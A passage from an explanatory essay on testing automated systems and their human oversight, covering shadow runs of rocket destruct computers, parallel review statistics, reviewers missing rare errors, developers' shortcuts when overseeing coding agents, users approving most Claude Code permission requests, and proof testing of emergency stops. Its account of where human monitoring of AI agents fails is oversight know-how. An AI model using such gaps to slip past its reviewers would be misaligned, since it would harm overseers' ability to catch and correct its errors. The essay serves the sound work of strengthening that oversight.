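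SpaceX later flew the system on several launches while an officer remained in charge. According to Phipps in *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration*, Air Force safety staff prepared the rules for each flight and analysed the data afterwards, which helped them refine the rules. The system first took charge on 19 February 2017, when a Falcon 9 carried supplies to the International Space Station. NASA's version made eight shadow flights before it took charge of a Rocket Lab Electron rocket in December 2019.

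One of the shadow flights shows why agreement with the safety officers is not enough. In May 2017, four minutes into the Electron's first flight, the ground equipment lost contact with the rocket and the safety officers ended the flight, as their procedures required. The rocket was on course. *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) reports that a contractor had misconfigured the equipment. If NASA's onboard unit had decided to keep flying, a simple agreement score would have counted that as an error. Parker lists the flight but does not give the unit's decision, which would be more informative than its decisions on several uneventful flights.

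Robert Cabana, then the director of NASA's Kennedy Space Center, said in Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos* that an officer might also err by destroying a rocket that was nearing its safety limit but already steering back. A computer can recalculate fast enough to detect the correction.

Shadow flights are a more realistic test for a flight safety computer than shadow driving is for a car. The computer does not affect the flight until it sends the command to end it, so up to that point it receives the same inputs in shadow mode as it would in charge. The same is true of other automatic stops that act only once, such as an order limit that would halt all trading. But shadow flights do not test the equipment that carries out the command. They could not have revealed a fault like the one on SpaceX's Starship in 2023, when the explosive charges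 failed to break up the rocket promptly.

### How much shadow running is enough?

NASA required its unit to be 99.9% reliable, with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, showing this through flights alone would take about 3,000 flights without a failure. DSIAC (2017), a US defence information service, counted just over 3,500 launches at Cape Canaveral in the previous 70 years. Eight faultless flights are consistent with a failure rate as high as 31%. Most of the evidence for the unit's reliability therefore has to come from the hundreds of other mandatory tests it went through.

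The trials also have to include the events the system is meant to act on. A normal flight can test whether the computer will wrongly destroy a healthy rocket, but only a stray rocket or a seeded error can test whether it will destroy a stray one. The second SickKids trial has a similar weakness, because only 28 of its patients had an obstructed kidney. Even if the model had caught all 28, it could still miss about 10% of such patients, no matter how many healthy kidneys it had examined.

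Human drivers in America have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, a company would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its software was at least as safe. Tesla's billions of miles in shadow mode don't count toward that total, because the software wasn't driving and couldn't have caused a crash. Someone would have to judge which disagreements between the software and the driver would have led to a fatal crash, and that is often impossible to tell from the log.

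Live miles avoid this problem, but they take much longer to collect. Tesla reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries with the self-driving system on, and it attributes no collisions to the system. That result is still consistent with a rate of one collision every 264,000 miles. The rate without supervision could be higher, since the engineers may have prevented some collisions. A major software update also weakens the old evidence, unless the company can show that the update did not change the tested behaviour.

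### What a shadow run shows about the people

A shadow run measures people's performance along with the machine's. At the brokerage, the firm would use the log and the blind judges' decisions to work out how many mistaken orders the traders had been missing and how long they took to catch the rest. These figures are worth collecting before launch because the firm can't measure them once the traders stop making the decisions.

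The same log is weak evidence of how well the traders would supervise the program, because they make their own decisions during the shadow run without seeing the program's answers. After launch they have to check those answers, and automation bias and complacency become a problem.

The brokerage can at least use the log to estimate the supervisors' workload before launch. If the program would have blocked 200 orders a day, and checking each one takes three minutes, supervision will take ten hours a day, which is too much for one person.

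To test supervision, the firm could have a second team watch the program's decisions in real time during the shadow run. The team would try to catch bad decisions, including errors the firm had planted, while the traders handled the real orders. The firm could then measure how many errors the team caught and how quickly. The team might be less careful than real supervisors because it would know that its decisions didn't affect real orders, or more careful because someone was watching.

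The new rocket system moved much of the human work to before launch. In *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*, Herman quotes Howard Schindzielorz, the chief engineer of the Air Force unit that runs the Florida range, as saying that the system "shifts the workload to the front-end". People still decide whether a rocket is clear to launch, and safety staff still write the rules. The set-up error on Falcon 1 and the misconfigured equipment on the Electron's first flight were both mistakes in preparation. A range that wants to test its human oversight should therefore plant errors in the settings and see whether staff find them before launch.

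## Do people who review live decisions in parallel catch the errors?

In parallel review, people separately judge a share of the live cases that a system decides. This restores part of the comparison with human decisions that was lost when the system took over the job. It can show that the system has started to go wrong, but usually only after many errors have taken effect, and reviewers miss a large share of the errors in the cases they review.

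Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people examine many results together so that someone can repair or retrain the system. Parallel review is a form of systemic oversight, and it rarely prevents harm to the customer whose case is reviewed.

### How parallel review works

Suppose an online marketplace lets a program decide 10,000 refund requests an hour and pays staff to review 1% of them, or 100 an hour, which software picks at random. The reviewers get the same information the program had, but they see its answer only after recording their own. A senior colleague then settles the disagreements blind, as in a shadow run.

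A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but reviewers spend most of their time on easy cases. The marketplace could have them concentrate on risky ones. Suppose the program makes 50 errors an hour, and 30 of them are among the 500 requests for large refunds. A random sample of 100 requests an hour would contain one error every two hours on average. If 80 of the 100 were for large refunds, reviewers would see almost five errors an hour.

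This has two drawbacks. Nearly 5% of the reviewed decisions would be wrong, compared with 0.5% of all decisions, so the marketplace would have to weight large and small refunds by their true numbers when estimating the overall error rate. It would also take nearly five times as long to notice a new fault among the small refunds.

In *double review*, two people judge the same case separately. If each catches half the errors, independently of the other, together they catch 75%. But each case takes twice the work. If the marketplace can do 100 reviews, it could check 100 requests once or 50 requests twice. Checking 50 twice would catch a quarter fewer errors.

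Double review of a sample is therefore more useful for estimating how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with six on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer also found about half of all the errors, the sample contains about 20, and the two reviewers together have found 16. The true number is probably higher, since some errors are hard for everyone to see.

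The share of cases on which two reviewers agree says little when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each flag ten of 1,000 decisions, and never flag the same one, still agree on 980 of them. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 98.02%, so kappa is about −0.01, meaning the reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance. If they had five flags in common, agreement would rise only from 98% to 99%, but kappa would rise to about 0.5.

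People can disagree a good deal even with written instructions. When Dissanayake and colleagues classified what their 36 participants asked and tested while working with a coding agent, a second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material. The two classifications agreed on 75% of that portion, with a kappa of 0.63.

### How many errors take effect first

If the program gets 0.5% of requests wrong, reviewers must check about 600 requests (3/0.005, by the rule of three) for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At 100 reviews an hour, that takes six hours, during which about 300 errors take effect. If reviewers catch only half of the errors they see, they need about 1,200 reviews for a 95% chance of catching one. That takes 12 hours, during which about 600 errors take effect.

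The same calculation works for any system that reviews a small share of its decisions. If *s* is the share reviewed and *d* is the share of sampled errors that reviewers catch, the number of errors that take effect before there is a 95% chance of catching one is:

errors ≈ 3 / (*s* × *d*)

This formula doesn't include the system's speed or error rate. As long as the marketplace keeps reviewing 1% of decisions, a program that works ten times faster or makes ten times as many mistakes reaches the same 600 errors ten times sooner.

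Parallel review is therefore a reasonable safeguard when each error is small and someone can reverse it, but a poor one when a single error can ruin the firm. With refunds, for example, 600 errors at $20 each cost $12,000.

Reviewing 10% of the requests would cut the 600 errors to 60, but at three minutes per request, the marketplace would need 50 reviewers on duty at all times instead of five. It might instead give the same five people more cases, leaving less time for each. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

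### When to halt

The marketplace expects some wrong refunds, so it needs a threshold for stopping the program rather than stopping it after a single error. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 0.5% but wants to stop the program if the rate reaches 2%. Six hours of review cover 600 requests, which contain three errors on average at 0.5% and 12 at 2%.

If the rule is to halt at eight errors, a healthy program will trigger it by chance in about 1% of six-hour periods, or once every three weeks. A faulty program will trigger it about 91% of the time. By then it will have made about 1,200 errors, so the marketplace should also halt at once for any single error above a certain size.

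These figures assume that reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch half, they report an average of six errors from the faulty program, and the rule detects it only about 26% of the time. Lowering the threshold to five would raise the detection rate to about 71%, with a false halt in about 2% of periods. The marketplace can't choose a sensible threshold until it knows how many errors its reviewers miss.

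### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Even rarer targets can be much harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

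Experience does not remove the problem. Researchers have found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking for hazards. Nearly all of this work concerns visual search, so the exact rates may not apply to someone reading refund requests. But a reviewer who sees 199 correct decisions for every wrong one has the same reason to expect the next one to be correct.

People seem to miss rare targets for several reasons at once. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one, decide more quickly that nothing is there and look at fewer objects. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes most misses to lapses of attention. Some misses may come from answering too hastily, since searchers allowed to correct their last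 answer can catch their own mistakes.

Haste and wandering attention don't seem to fully explain why people miss rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing down searchers' answers and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

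Wolfe's team later tested newly trained airport screeners on five sets of images, with threats common only in the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that they did better in the fourth set and stayed better in the fifth, when threats were rare again.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

Reviewers who see the machine's answer before they judge tend to accept it. In one study, 27 radiologists read mammograms less accurately when an AI's suggestion was wrong. Hiding the answer until reviewers have judged prevents this. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, who found that "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think about a problem before or while they get the AI's help, can reduce overreliance on AI. The finding supports having reviewers judge first, but it covers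 several designs, so it does not show how much the order matters by itself.

Judging first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole job. Suppose a reviewer can decide 20 requests an hour without seeing the program's answer, or check 60 with it visible. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors when judging first and 30% when seeing the answer, checking visible answers will still find 50% more errors per hour. The marketplace could show reviewers the answer in most cases and have them judge first on a smaller sample to estimate the true error rate.

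Reviewers of an AI agent's code can hardly work with its answer hidden, because the code is what they have to judge. But before reading it, they could write down what the code must do and a few tests that would expose a mistake.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports seed errors on a large scale. A *threat image projection* system adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message immediately appears saying that the threat was fake. Managers use the results to monitor each screener, and screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to take more training. Many countries require airports to use such a system.

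The strongest argument for testing airport screeners with fake bombs is that it measures their performance while they do their real job. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could never work out a screener's detection rate from them. The fake ones may also make screeners better at finding real threats, because screeners see threats more often.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this second idea on students who searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one experiment with 32 students, each target appeared in a tenth of the ordinary trials, and the students found 68.0% of the targets. When the researchers mixed in trials that always contained a target and were followed by feedback, the students found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary trials. False alarms did not rise significantly.

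Eye tracking showed that the students looked at about as many objects as before, but looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers had seeded most often. In another experiment, some students saw only one of the two targets in the extra trials. They got better at finding that target but not the other. Seeding only guns at an airport therefore probably won't make screeners better at finding bombs.

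Seeding also uses up reviewers' time. A quarter of the trials in the 32-student experiment were seeded. If the marketplace gave a quarter of its reviews to planted errors, its reviewers would see 75 real errors for every 100 they would have seen without seeding. At the students' detection rates, they would catch 57 of them, compared with 68 without seeding. Seeding might raise the detection rate more where errors are much rarer than in this experiment. Still, a firm that reviews only a sample should seed sparingly, and mainly to measure its reviewers. Airport screeners have to look at every bag, so fake threats slow the queue but don't replace real bags.

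Seeding may also add little to other safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases with known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. This is evidence against using seeding to find more cancers, though seeding could still help identify which readers miss them.

The fake threats also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a representative sample of projected images, because some contain visible flaws or show a threat where it could not realistically be. Such images can inflate screeners' detection rates. If half of the fakes are so obvious that everyone spots them, a screener who finds 80% of all fakes finds only 60% of the realistic ones.

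### People who oversee coding agents

Developers who use AI agents to write software do a kind of parallel review every day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and mostly reviewed its output afterward, taking shortcuts as they did so.

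Some people checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent most in areas they knew least. One released a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when the results matched, although two agents, like two reviewers, can make the same mistake.

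One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. The interviews show what developers say they do but don't measure how many errors they miss. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to work without watching them. Agents now often work for hours without a break, so the same shortcuts probably leave more of their work unchecked.

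In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 developers said they worried about subtle bugs that pass review, making this the most common concern.

An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows where such reviews fail. Participants fixed 28 of 71 planted defects, and the researchers traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks.

| What participants did | Number of tasks |
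|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed another two defects without a targeted check.

Most participants checked something, but often not in a way that would reveal the error. In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges, and the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

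Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The difference doesn't prove that more time would help, since fixing a defect itself takes time.

Feedback may help more. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They resolved 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often. Practice could explain some of this improvement, as could participants looking for traps after learning that the tasks contained them.

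Agents often leave evidence that a reviewer could use. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model examine the full logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A person who knew what to look for in the log might have done better. However, people can have a lot to review. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems with almost equal accuracy, in which people had to review about 30% of one system's work and 39% of the other's to reach a reliability target of 76%.

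### How often users say yes

Some coding agents ask the user for permission before they act. Until August 2026, Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97% and announced that an automatic check would replace most of the requests by default on several subscription plans.

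Users can approve most requests and still be careful. If 3% of requests were dangerous and users rejected exactly those, they would approve 97% without making an error. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve, but many avoid being asked smaller questions. By June 2026, 62% had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

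Anthropic also ran an experiment with a planted error, which is much better evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and at one point replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to promote its automatic check, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people do badly. The sample is large, though, and only a large bias could account for the gap between 13.6% and a reassuring figure.

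A user who reviews every request but catches only 5% of the dangerous ones stops no more of them than a perfect reviewer who checks a random 5% of requests before they run. Asking people to approve everything therefore achieves little if it wears out their attention. Developers seem to agree, as 11 of the 21 in the *Hedwig* survey preferred to check in at important milestones.

### What seeded errors can and cannot establish

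A firm knows how many errors it seeded, so it can measure the share its reviewers catch and use that share to estimate how many real errors they missed. If the marketplace's reviewers catch half of the seeded errors and find three real errors in 1,200 requests, the sample probably contained about six real errors. The program's error rate is then about 0.5%, twice the rate the reviewers found.

Planting only a few errors gives a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. At those rates, with 1% of requests under review, about 460 to 860 errors would take effect before the marketplace had a 95% chance of catching one.

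More seeds would narrow that range, but only for the kinds of error the marketplace thought to plant. In the coding experiment, success varied so widely from task to task that the overall average is a poor guide to the next defect. The marketplace can choose better seeds by copying errors that customers, auditors or other firms have found.

Seeding also raises the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people find errors more easily when errors are more common. A rate measured in a month with many planted errors will probably be too high for a month with none. The marketplace should therefore plant errors at a low, steady rate all year, not only in the week before an audit.

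A planted error must never take effect. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text on the tester's screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did nothing. The marketplace would need a similar safeguard to ensure that approving a planted refund doesn't pay out any money.

Finally, a reviewer can catch every planted error without anyone stopping the program. To test both the review and the halt, the marketplace could plant eight errors within six hours, enough to cross its threshold, without warning the person who has to order the halt. It would then record how long the program kept running after the eighth report.

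## Does an emergency stop work when it is used?

Most emergency stops sit unused for months or years, and a broken one usually looks just like a working one. An operator may therefore discover that a stop is broken only when the program doesn't halt. Engineers at chemical plants have long faced this problem and can estimate the chance that a stop has already failed. Much of their method also works for software.

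### From trigger to safe state

*An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* (Kriescher, 2025) covers valves that shut off dangerous liquids and gases in an emergency. One such valve keeps a tank of liquefied natural gas from overfilling. A control system normally keeps the level steady, and an alarm alerts the operator if it rises too far. If the level still keeps rising, a separate gauge signals a safety computer, which cuts the current to a small electric valve. This lets compressed air escape from a cylinder, and a spring then turns the main valve 90 degrees, closing the pipe.

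Any link in this chain can fail. The gauge can stick, the spring can break or the main valve can seize. Modern gauges and safety computers check themselves for many faults while they run, but shutdown valves generally don't. The valve also has to close in time, so engineers count closing too slowly as a dangerous failure.

The operator then needs to know whether the stop has worked. A position indicator can read "closed" even though the ball inside the valve has not turned all the way. Measuring the flow beyond the valve would give better evidence.

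If a person has to trigger the stop, that person is another possible point of failure. In August 1998 an American Titan IV rocket lost control about 40 seconds into its flight, and safety staff did not destroy it until 45 seconds. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket drifted off course and crashed near a village, killing six people by the official count and perhaps hundreds by independent ones. The rocket carried a destruct system, but O'Callaghan, writing in the magazine *Aerospace America*, cites a retired US Air Force officer who said China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site; testing the explosives would not have revealed that problem.

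### Cutting the power or braking first

Machine-safety standards distinguish two main ways to stop in an emergency. A *category 0* stop immediately cuts power to the motors and lets the machine coast. A *category 1* stop keeps the power on to brake the machine in a controlled way, then cuts it once the machine has stopped.

Suppose a drum spins 20 times a second and takes 40 seconds to coast to a halt. After a category 0 stop, it turns about 400 more times. With a powered brake that stops it in two seconds, it turns only 20 more times. That is much safer for someone whose sleeve is caught in it, but the brake works only if the motor and its electronics do. A designer can guard against their failure with a separate timer that cuts the power after three seconds, whether or not the drum has stopped. After a category 0 stop, people have to stay clear until the machine is still, according to a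 manual from the equipment maker Schneider Electric.

Similarly, a brokerage can disconnect a trading program from the exchange immediately, or first have the program cancel its waiting orders. Cancelling first leaves fewer open orders to deal with, but it relies on software that may be causing the trouble, so it needs a time limit. For some systems, such as a car on a motorway, any sudden stop is dangerous.

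A machine with an emergency stop still needs guards over its dangerous parts. The standards call the stop a "complementary protective measure", according to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, because it does not prevent people from being exposed to the danger.

### Keeping the stop separate

The gas tank has separate gauges for its controller, alarm and shutdown. If the controller and the shutdown shared a gauge and it stuck at "half full", the controller would keep filling the tank and the shutdown would never start.

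The shutdown valve doesn't need power to close. Electric current and compressed air hold it open against a spring, so if a cable breaks or the air supply fails, the spring closes it. This design makes false alarms more likely, and a needless shutdown is expensive. Designers can reduce false alarms by fitting three pressure sensors and requiring two to agree.

A rocket's destruct system can't work this way, because a loose wire would destroy a healthy rocket. It needs power and working explosives at the moment of use, so testing it is even more important.

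An emergency stop for a trading program should run on a separate computer between the program and the exchange. If the program checks its own limits, a bug that makes it send too many orders may also keep it from counting them.

### Knight Capital's broken stop

That is roughly what happened at Knight Capital. Power Peg, the disused function that kept sending orders in August 2012, once had a built-in stop. It counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the software, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop, so the fault went unnoticed for seven years.

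In 2012 Knight's engineers activated their new code with the same setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On the server the technician had missed, that setting still switched on Power Peg.

The 97 e-mails that nobody acted on identified the error as "Power Peg disabled". They named the right function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and they included no instructions for responding. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring these messages could have prevented the disaster. A second technician checking the installation could also have prevented it.

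Once trading began, another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. On average, the router made nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. At that pace, a separate counter set to disconnect the router after 100 trades per order would have done so in about 14 seconds, when Knight had lost roughly $2.4 million. A real limit might have to be higher to allow for large orders, but even one many times higher would have prevented most of the loss.

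Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their losses passed a limit. The router had a control on order prices, but it did not apply to the 212 orders that set off the runaway trading, because Knight had received them before the market opened.

That left people to decide when to disconnect, and they had no rule for it. When they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, those servers began running Power Peg too. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible repair, but they did it while the system was still connected to the market. If they had disconnected the router first, a wrong guess would have cost almost nothing.

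Knight paid a $12 million penalty, which was small next to its loss, and had to hire an outside consultant to review its controls, including its incident response plans. The SEC criticised the firm for reacting too narrowly to earlier mistakes. After a trading desk used test data in the live market in 2011, Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

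### The chance that a stop has already failed

A *proof test* is a periodic test meant to find hidden faults like the one in Power Peg. The longer an emergency stop goes without a proof test, the more likely it is to be broken when someone needs it.

Suppose dangerous hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per year, and a perfect proof test every *T* years finds and repairs them all. The chance that a fault appears between two tests is about λ*T*. On average it appears halfway through, so the stop is out of order for half of the interval. The average probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is therefore about:

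PFD ≈ λ*T* / 2

If λ is 0.02, or one fault in 50 years, yearly testing gives an average chance of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 1% that the stop is broken. If nobody tests the stop for ten years, the average rises to about 10%, or exactly 9.4%, because the formula slightly overstates the risk over long periods. By the end of the tenth year, the chance that the stop is broken is 18%.

It is optimistic to assume that a test is perfect. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, explain that a perfect test would have to take place under the same conditions as a real emergency, reveal every hidden fault and cause no new ones. Any repair would also have to leave the equipment as good as new. At Three Mile Island, for example, a test caused a new fault by disabling the backup water supply.

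If a test finds only a share *C* of the faults, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after *M* years, the formula becomes:

PFD ≈ *C* × λ*T* / 2 + (1 − *C*) × λ*M* / 2

With a yearly test that finds 80% of faults and an overhaul every ten years, the chance that the stop fails when used is 2.8%. Faults that the test finds contribute 0.8 percentage points, and the 20% that it misses contribute 2.0, which is more than 70% of the risk.

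| Testing over ten years, with λ = 0.02 | Average chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| Yearly test that finds every fault | 1% |
| Yearly test that finds 95% | about 1.5% |
| Six-monthly test that finds 80% | 2.4% |
| Yearly test that finds 80% | 2.8% |
| No test | about 10% |

In this example, finding more faults helps much more than testing twice as often. Some faults may appear only when the stop is used for real. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) treats these as a separate group and suggests that an overhaul could include a real demand on the equipment. For a brokerage, this would mean disconnecting the live router, preferably at a quiet time.

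Software does not wear out. Its emergency stop usually breaks when someone changes the code or something connected to it, so it needs a different testing schedule. If a firm makes 50 changes a year and one in 2,500 breaks the stop, λ is still 0.02, but the firm can test the stop after every change instead of waiting for an annual test. If Knight had done this in 2005, it could have found the fault in Power Peg before the fault did any harm.

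### How often real valves fail

Kriescher collected maintenance and test records for 387 shutdown valves, covering about 54 million hours of operation. One group of 130 valves had 27 dangerous failures in about nine years, a rate of 2.3% per valve per year. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.5% and 3.3%. If each fault had stayed hidden until a yearly test, about one test in 44 would have found a fault.

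These valves failed more often than most. Industry databases give rates from about 0.2% to 2.2% a year, so the 2% in the example above is near the high end. A refinery with 300 valves that failed as often as these would get about seven new faults a year. Even if yearly tests found every fault, three or four valves would be out of order on an average day.

The most common dangerous fault was failure to close, followed by closing too slowly and leaking when closed. The HSE's records show a similar pattern for the valves that isolate offshore platforms from their pipelines, with 109 failures to close.

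Experts disagree widely about what share of faults a test finds. For one common test, in which staff fully close the valve while the plant is shut down, published estimates range from 35% to 90%. With a failure rate (λ) of 0.02 per year, yearly tests and an overhaul every ten years, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 6.9% using the lowest estimate and 1.9% using the highest. An operator could therefore make a plant look safer by choosing the higher estimate.

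Kriescher estimated 81% to 87% from the plants' records, assuming that the test finds every valve that closes slowly or not at all but misses every leak. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because most of the companies did not test for leaks and some leaks may not have been recorded. But a small leak often matters less than a valve stuck open, since reducing the flow is usually enough to prevent an accident.

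The average also does not show how much sites differ. Havtil, the Norwegian regulator of offshore safety, found significant variation between facilities in its 2025 data on safety barriers. Several barriers that had fallen short of the industry's requirements were improving, and Havtil thought better testing might be part of the reason.

Full tests are expensive because they often require a plant to shut down. Kriescher cites a cost of about £17,000 an hour, so a four-hour test costs £68,000. For a valve with a 1% probability of failure on demand, moving from yearly to quarterly tests would cut that probability to 0.25% and cost an extra £204,000 a year. If the plant needs the valve in an emergency once every ten years, the extra tests would prevent 0.00075 accidents a year, so they would pay for themselves only if an accident cost at least £272 million.

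Many plants therefore use *partial stroke tests*, which move the valve by 5% to 20% of its travel while the plant keeps running. This can show that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it closes fully, quickly or tightly. Kriescher's figures suggest that such a test could find about half of the dangerous faults. Adding a monthly partial stroke test to a perfect yearly test would cut the PFD from 1% to about 0.54%.

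A software firm can do something similar by halting one server out of many. It can often run a full test too. A brokerage, for example, can halt its whole trading system on a Sunday without losing any business. But a Sunday test doesn't reproduce all the conditions of a real emergency. Knight's monitoring screen lagged only when trading was heavy, so the firm would have needed to simulate a busy market to notice the problem.

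A refinery can estimate λ from hundreds of similar valves at other plants, but a company that builds its own software stop has no such records and has to rely on its own tests. The 299 tests without a failure that would show a failure rate below 1% take only five hours at a minute each. Varying the load, the fault and the state of the network from one test to the next is harder.

### What a second stop adds

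Some faults disable two emergency stops at once. Engineers call these *common-cause failures*. Two valves can seize because of the same dirt or lose the same power supply, or a technician can make the same mistake on both. If each stop fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both will fail together 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%). Common-cause failures usually make the real figure much higher.

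Let β be the share of faults that affect both stops. If staff test both at the same time and either one is enough to halt the system, the chance that both fail is about:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λ*T*)² / 3 + βλ*T* / 2

The left-hand term covers separate faults that happen to overlap, and the right-hand term covers shared ones.

| Stops, with λ = 0.02 and perfect yearly tests | Average chance that all fail |
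|---|---|
| One | 1% |
| Two, with no shared faults | 0.013% |
| Two, with 10% of faults shared | 0.11% |
| Two, with 30% of faults shared | 0.31% |
| Three, with 10% of faults shared by all | 0.10% |

If two emergency stops share 10% of their faults, having the second makes failure nine times less likely, compared with 75 times if the two were fully independent. A third stop reduces the chance of failure very little further. Poor testing also makes it more likely that both fail: if the yearly test finds only 80% of faults, these two stops fail together about 0.4% of the time.

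Nobody can measure β precisely, because common-cause failures are rare. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital control systems in nuclear plants, estimates β by scoring features of the design. A design with the worst score in every category gets a β of 0.3.

A β of 0.3 may be far too low for two copies of the same program. Both will make the same mistake when given the same input, so β for software bugs is close to 1 and the second copy adds almost no protection against them. Knight's eight servers shared a fault in this way after the attempted repair.

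A backup stop is better if it works differently from the main one. If the main stop is a command to the trading program, the backup could be a device that cuts the program's network connection. It should have its own power supply, and a different person should test it on a different day. Adding a second button in another room adds little protection if both buttons send their signal through the same network.

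### The rocket that took 40 seconds to break up

SpaceX's Starship first flew on top of its booster in April 2023. When the rocket left its planned path, lost height and began to tumble, its automatic safety system issued a destruct command. The explosive charges were supposed to tear open the tanks and destroy the rocket almost instantly, but O'Callaghan reports that it tumbled in one piece for about another 40 seconds.

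SpaceX's statement, as reposted by the website Tesla Oracle, says that all the detonators fired as expected and that the rocket broke up after an "unexpected delay", 237 seconds after the engines ignited. Charlie Garcia, an engineer at another space company, studied the video frame by frame and saw gas venting just after three minutes, which he thought might have been the charges going off without destroying the rocket. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the tanks had taken too long to rupture and that the system needed a much longer explosive cord. He also thought that falling into thicker air had probably helped break up the rocket, so the emergency stop may not have destroyed the rocket by itself.

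Nobody was hurt, because the rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico. Soon after lift-off, the same fault could have put spectators in danger.

Leaving the decision to a computer saves about three to five seconds, but on this Starship flight the delay after the decision was about ten times as long. The record of automatic destruct systems on SpaceX's Falcon 9 was poor evidence that the charges on Starship, a much larger rocket, could break it up.

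The US aviation regulator gave SpaceX 63 corrective actions to complete before the next launch, covering the destruct system and other areas such as the launch pad. In September, SpaceX began installing a new destruct system on the next rocket. It said it had improved the system and put it through its approval tests again.

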